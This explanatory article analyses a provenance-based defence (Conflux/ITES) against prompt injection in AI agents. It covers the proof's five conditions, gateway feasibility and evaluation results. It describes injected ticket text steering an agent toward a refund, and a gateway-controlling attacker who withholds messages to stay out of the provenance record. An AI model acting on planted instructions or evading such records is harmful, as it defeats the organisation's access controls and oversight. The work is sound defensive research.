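Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an action under their rule can't escalate privilege if five conditions hold. They assume nothing about the model, so the result holds even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

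| Condition | What it requires | Could a gateway like AgentCore meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: mediation | Every covered action passes through ITES and runs only if ITES and the separate checks allow it | Yes, if the company closes every other route |
| A2: accurate provenance | The record names everyone whose input affected the action, and copying text never removes its author | No, the agent's runtime has to keep this record |
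| A3: rule conformance | The program applies exactly the rule above | Not as sold, but the vendor could add it |
| A4: binding and recheck | The action that runs is the one ITES approved, and permissions are still current at that moment | Mostly |
| A5: known, non-empty set | Every input has a known author, and there is at least one | Only with the record from A2 |

The proof follows a session step by step. Reading a document can only add names to the list, because A2 keeps the original author attached to copied text. When the agent proposes an action, A1 and A3 ensure that everyone on the list has permission, and A5 ensures that the list is usable. A2 also ensures that the list includes everyone who actually influenced the action. A4 ensures that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.

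The theorem doesn't cover side channels, such as what an outsider can learn from delays or error messages. It also takes the organization's permissions as given. If a company lets every employee issue refunds of any size, ITES will enforce that policy.

### Which conditions a gateway can meet

Gateways do best on A1 because they enforce their rules outside the agent's code. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, may block more of the ways to bypass a gateway. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview that denies access to tools and network destinations by default and enforces this outside the agent's runtime.

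AWS warns that AgentCore's rules about earlier calls don't control requests between a gateway and runtimes in another account or region. If a request passes through a company's own server, that server has to forward the token that links the calls.

AgentCore could meet most of A4 as it stands, because the gateway forwards the same call it checks. When a customer adds or updates a rule about earlier calls, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and the next call in any of them fails. It handles roles less well, because it takes them from the employee's login token, so a role that the company has withdrawn may still count until the token expires.

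For A3, the gateway would have to check several people for each call instead of only the caller, as it does now. A vendor could probably do this by running the existing rule engine once for each person on the list and requiring every run to permit the call. Writing the permissions would be harder. Customers and suppliers never call the company's tools, so its access control system is unlikely to have rules about what their words may influence. The promise of reusing existing permissions therefore looks optimistic for agents that read outside mail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that integration with the policy languages companies already use is still in progress.

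A2 is the condition that requires changes to the agent. AgentCore's history, as AWS documents it, doesn't include who wrote the contents of a call. A company could have read_ticket return a verified author for every message, and a gateway could collect those names. But the model's input also includes standing instructions, saved notes and text the employee has pasted into the request, which might not pass through a gateway on tool traffic. The runtime assembles all of this input, so it is the natural place to keep the list of authors. This is a smaller change than CaMeL requires, because the agent can keep its ordinary planner.

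A2 also has an odd consequence for agent firewalls. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a gateway and withholds one of two conflicting messages. The model then acts on the other message, which has a trustworthy author, and the attacker does not appear in the record. To prevent this, the record must include any filter that controls what reaches the model. A firewall that deletes passages from tickets would therefore count as an influence on everything the agent does afterwards, and would need permission for that influence.

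### What a proxy can't see

Even a gateway with a verified author for every tool result couldn't determine which results influenced a particular call. Suppose Ana's record shows a purchase of $450, and a stranger claims in her ticket that the company always refunds 10% for late repairs. The agent then makes a call to refund $45. The model calculated that amount from both texts, and it appears in neither, but the gateway receives only the two results and the finished call.

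Narisetty and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to adding provenance to an existing agent from outside, because a layer that handles only tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. They leave open whether anyone can solve this without instrumenting the model.

A proxy could search earlier results for the values in each call, as ROPE does with the texts that the agent reads. A rule that accepted only values found in trusted text would block the $45 refund, but it would also block a correct refund that the agent had calculated. If the proxy used the search to find out who influenced the call, it would miss the stranger, as well as any text that persuaded the agent to act without supplying a value.

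Conflux works out responsibility only from its records. It ignores the model's own account of which text it relied on, because planted text could affect that account too. Without a reliable way to inspect the model's internals, Conflux has to assume that everything the model has read influenced everything it does next. That assumption satisfies A2 if the list of what the model has read is complete, but it brings back the over-tainting that FIDES tries to reduce.

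### The evidence so far

Nobody has yet shown that Conflux protects a working agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran only AgentDojo tasks in which the agent read data and changed nothing. ITES is meant to control actions with outside effects, so these runs couldn't test it. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about how much useful work an agent would complete.

The researchers also used a program called SLED to check small mathematical models of the defence. SLED treats the language model as an opponent that may propose any valid action, then explores every sequence that follows, up to a limit. It found no violation in five models with 30 or 58 states each. To test whether SLED can find faults, the researchers gave it 20 tasks, some with a deliberately faulty defence, and it found an unsafe path in five of them.

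Larger models quickly become too big to search. Of 12 environments with 3 to 24 principals, SLED finished searching only three to a depth of three steps. It stopped the other searches after an hour, in one case after nearly 259 million sequences.

A second program, SLED-V, checks a formal description of the rule with solvers. Two solvers and a reference program agreed on all 11 variants tested. But the reference model of the rule contains only one principal, one action and one permission, so it can't cover actions that several people influence, the situation Conflux is designed for. The theorem covers that situation, but nobody has proved that the software follows the theorem's rule.

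### When many authors block honest work

A long session can collect dozens of authors, and ITES permits only what all of them may do. How much work this blocks depends partly on how precisely the system records who wrote what. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of keeping this record, using 351 artificial cases and no language model. The agent could complete the task safely in 208 cases, and another 48 were open to attack if the system checked the wrong people.

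| Who goes on the list | Average number of people | Safe tasks completed, out of 208 | Vulnerable cases left open, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 | 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 173 | 0 |
| Authenticated, actual contributors | 3.08 | 208 | 0 |

The top row is close to what an ordinary gateway does when it checks only the caller. The middle row might describe a shared document that nine people can edit, where the system doesn't know who wrote which part. That setup blocked 35 safe tasks, or about 17%. Better records of authorship removed all of these refusals, but the cases specified exactly who had contributed. A real agent that had read ten emails and used one would still list all ten senders.

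The researchers propose planning the order in which the agent reads and acts, which they call exposure planning. If Ava asks for a payment and a summary of Ben's report, the agent can make the payment before it opens the report, so Ben's lack of permission to pay doesn't matter.

The paper's more complicated example has an error. One action needs only A's document and only A may perform it, while a second needs only B's document and only B may perform it. According to the paper, the agent can read A's document, perform the first action, read B's document and perform the second. But under the paper's own rule, A is still on the list when the agent attempts the second action and would block it. The agent would have to read B's document and perform the second action in a separate branch that has never read A's document, which the design allows.

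Planning can't help when an action needs information from someone who lacks permission for that action. In the Airbnb example, Bob's message leads to a document with the booking details, and Bob presumably has no permission to spend the user's money. The user could grant it through delegation, which Conflux defines as a recorded permission for one specific action that can be set to expire and limited to a single use. ITES doesn't yet accept delegations while it runs, and even if it did, each one would be another approval for the user to read.

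The support desk has the same difficulty, because the agent can't write a fix before it reads the ticket. Summarizing the thread in a separate branch doesn't remove the stranger from the list, since a branch's output keeps the names of all its authors. Even if the agent only picked one of the company's prepared replies, the stranger's name would stay attached to the choice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an older idea from computer security, certified procedures that turn unreliable data into reliable data, might show when a system can safely drop a name, but they leave this to future work.
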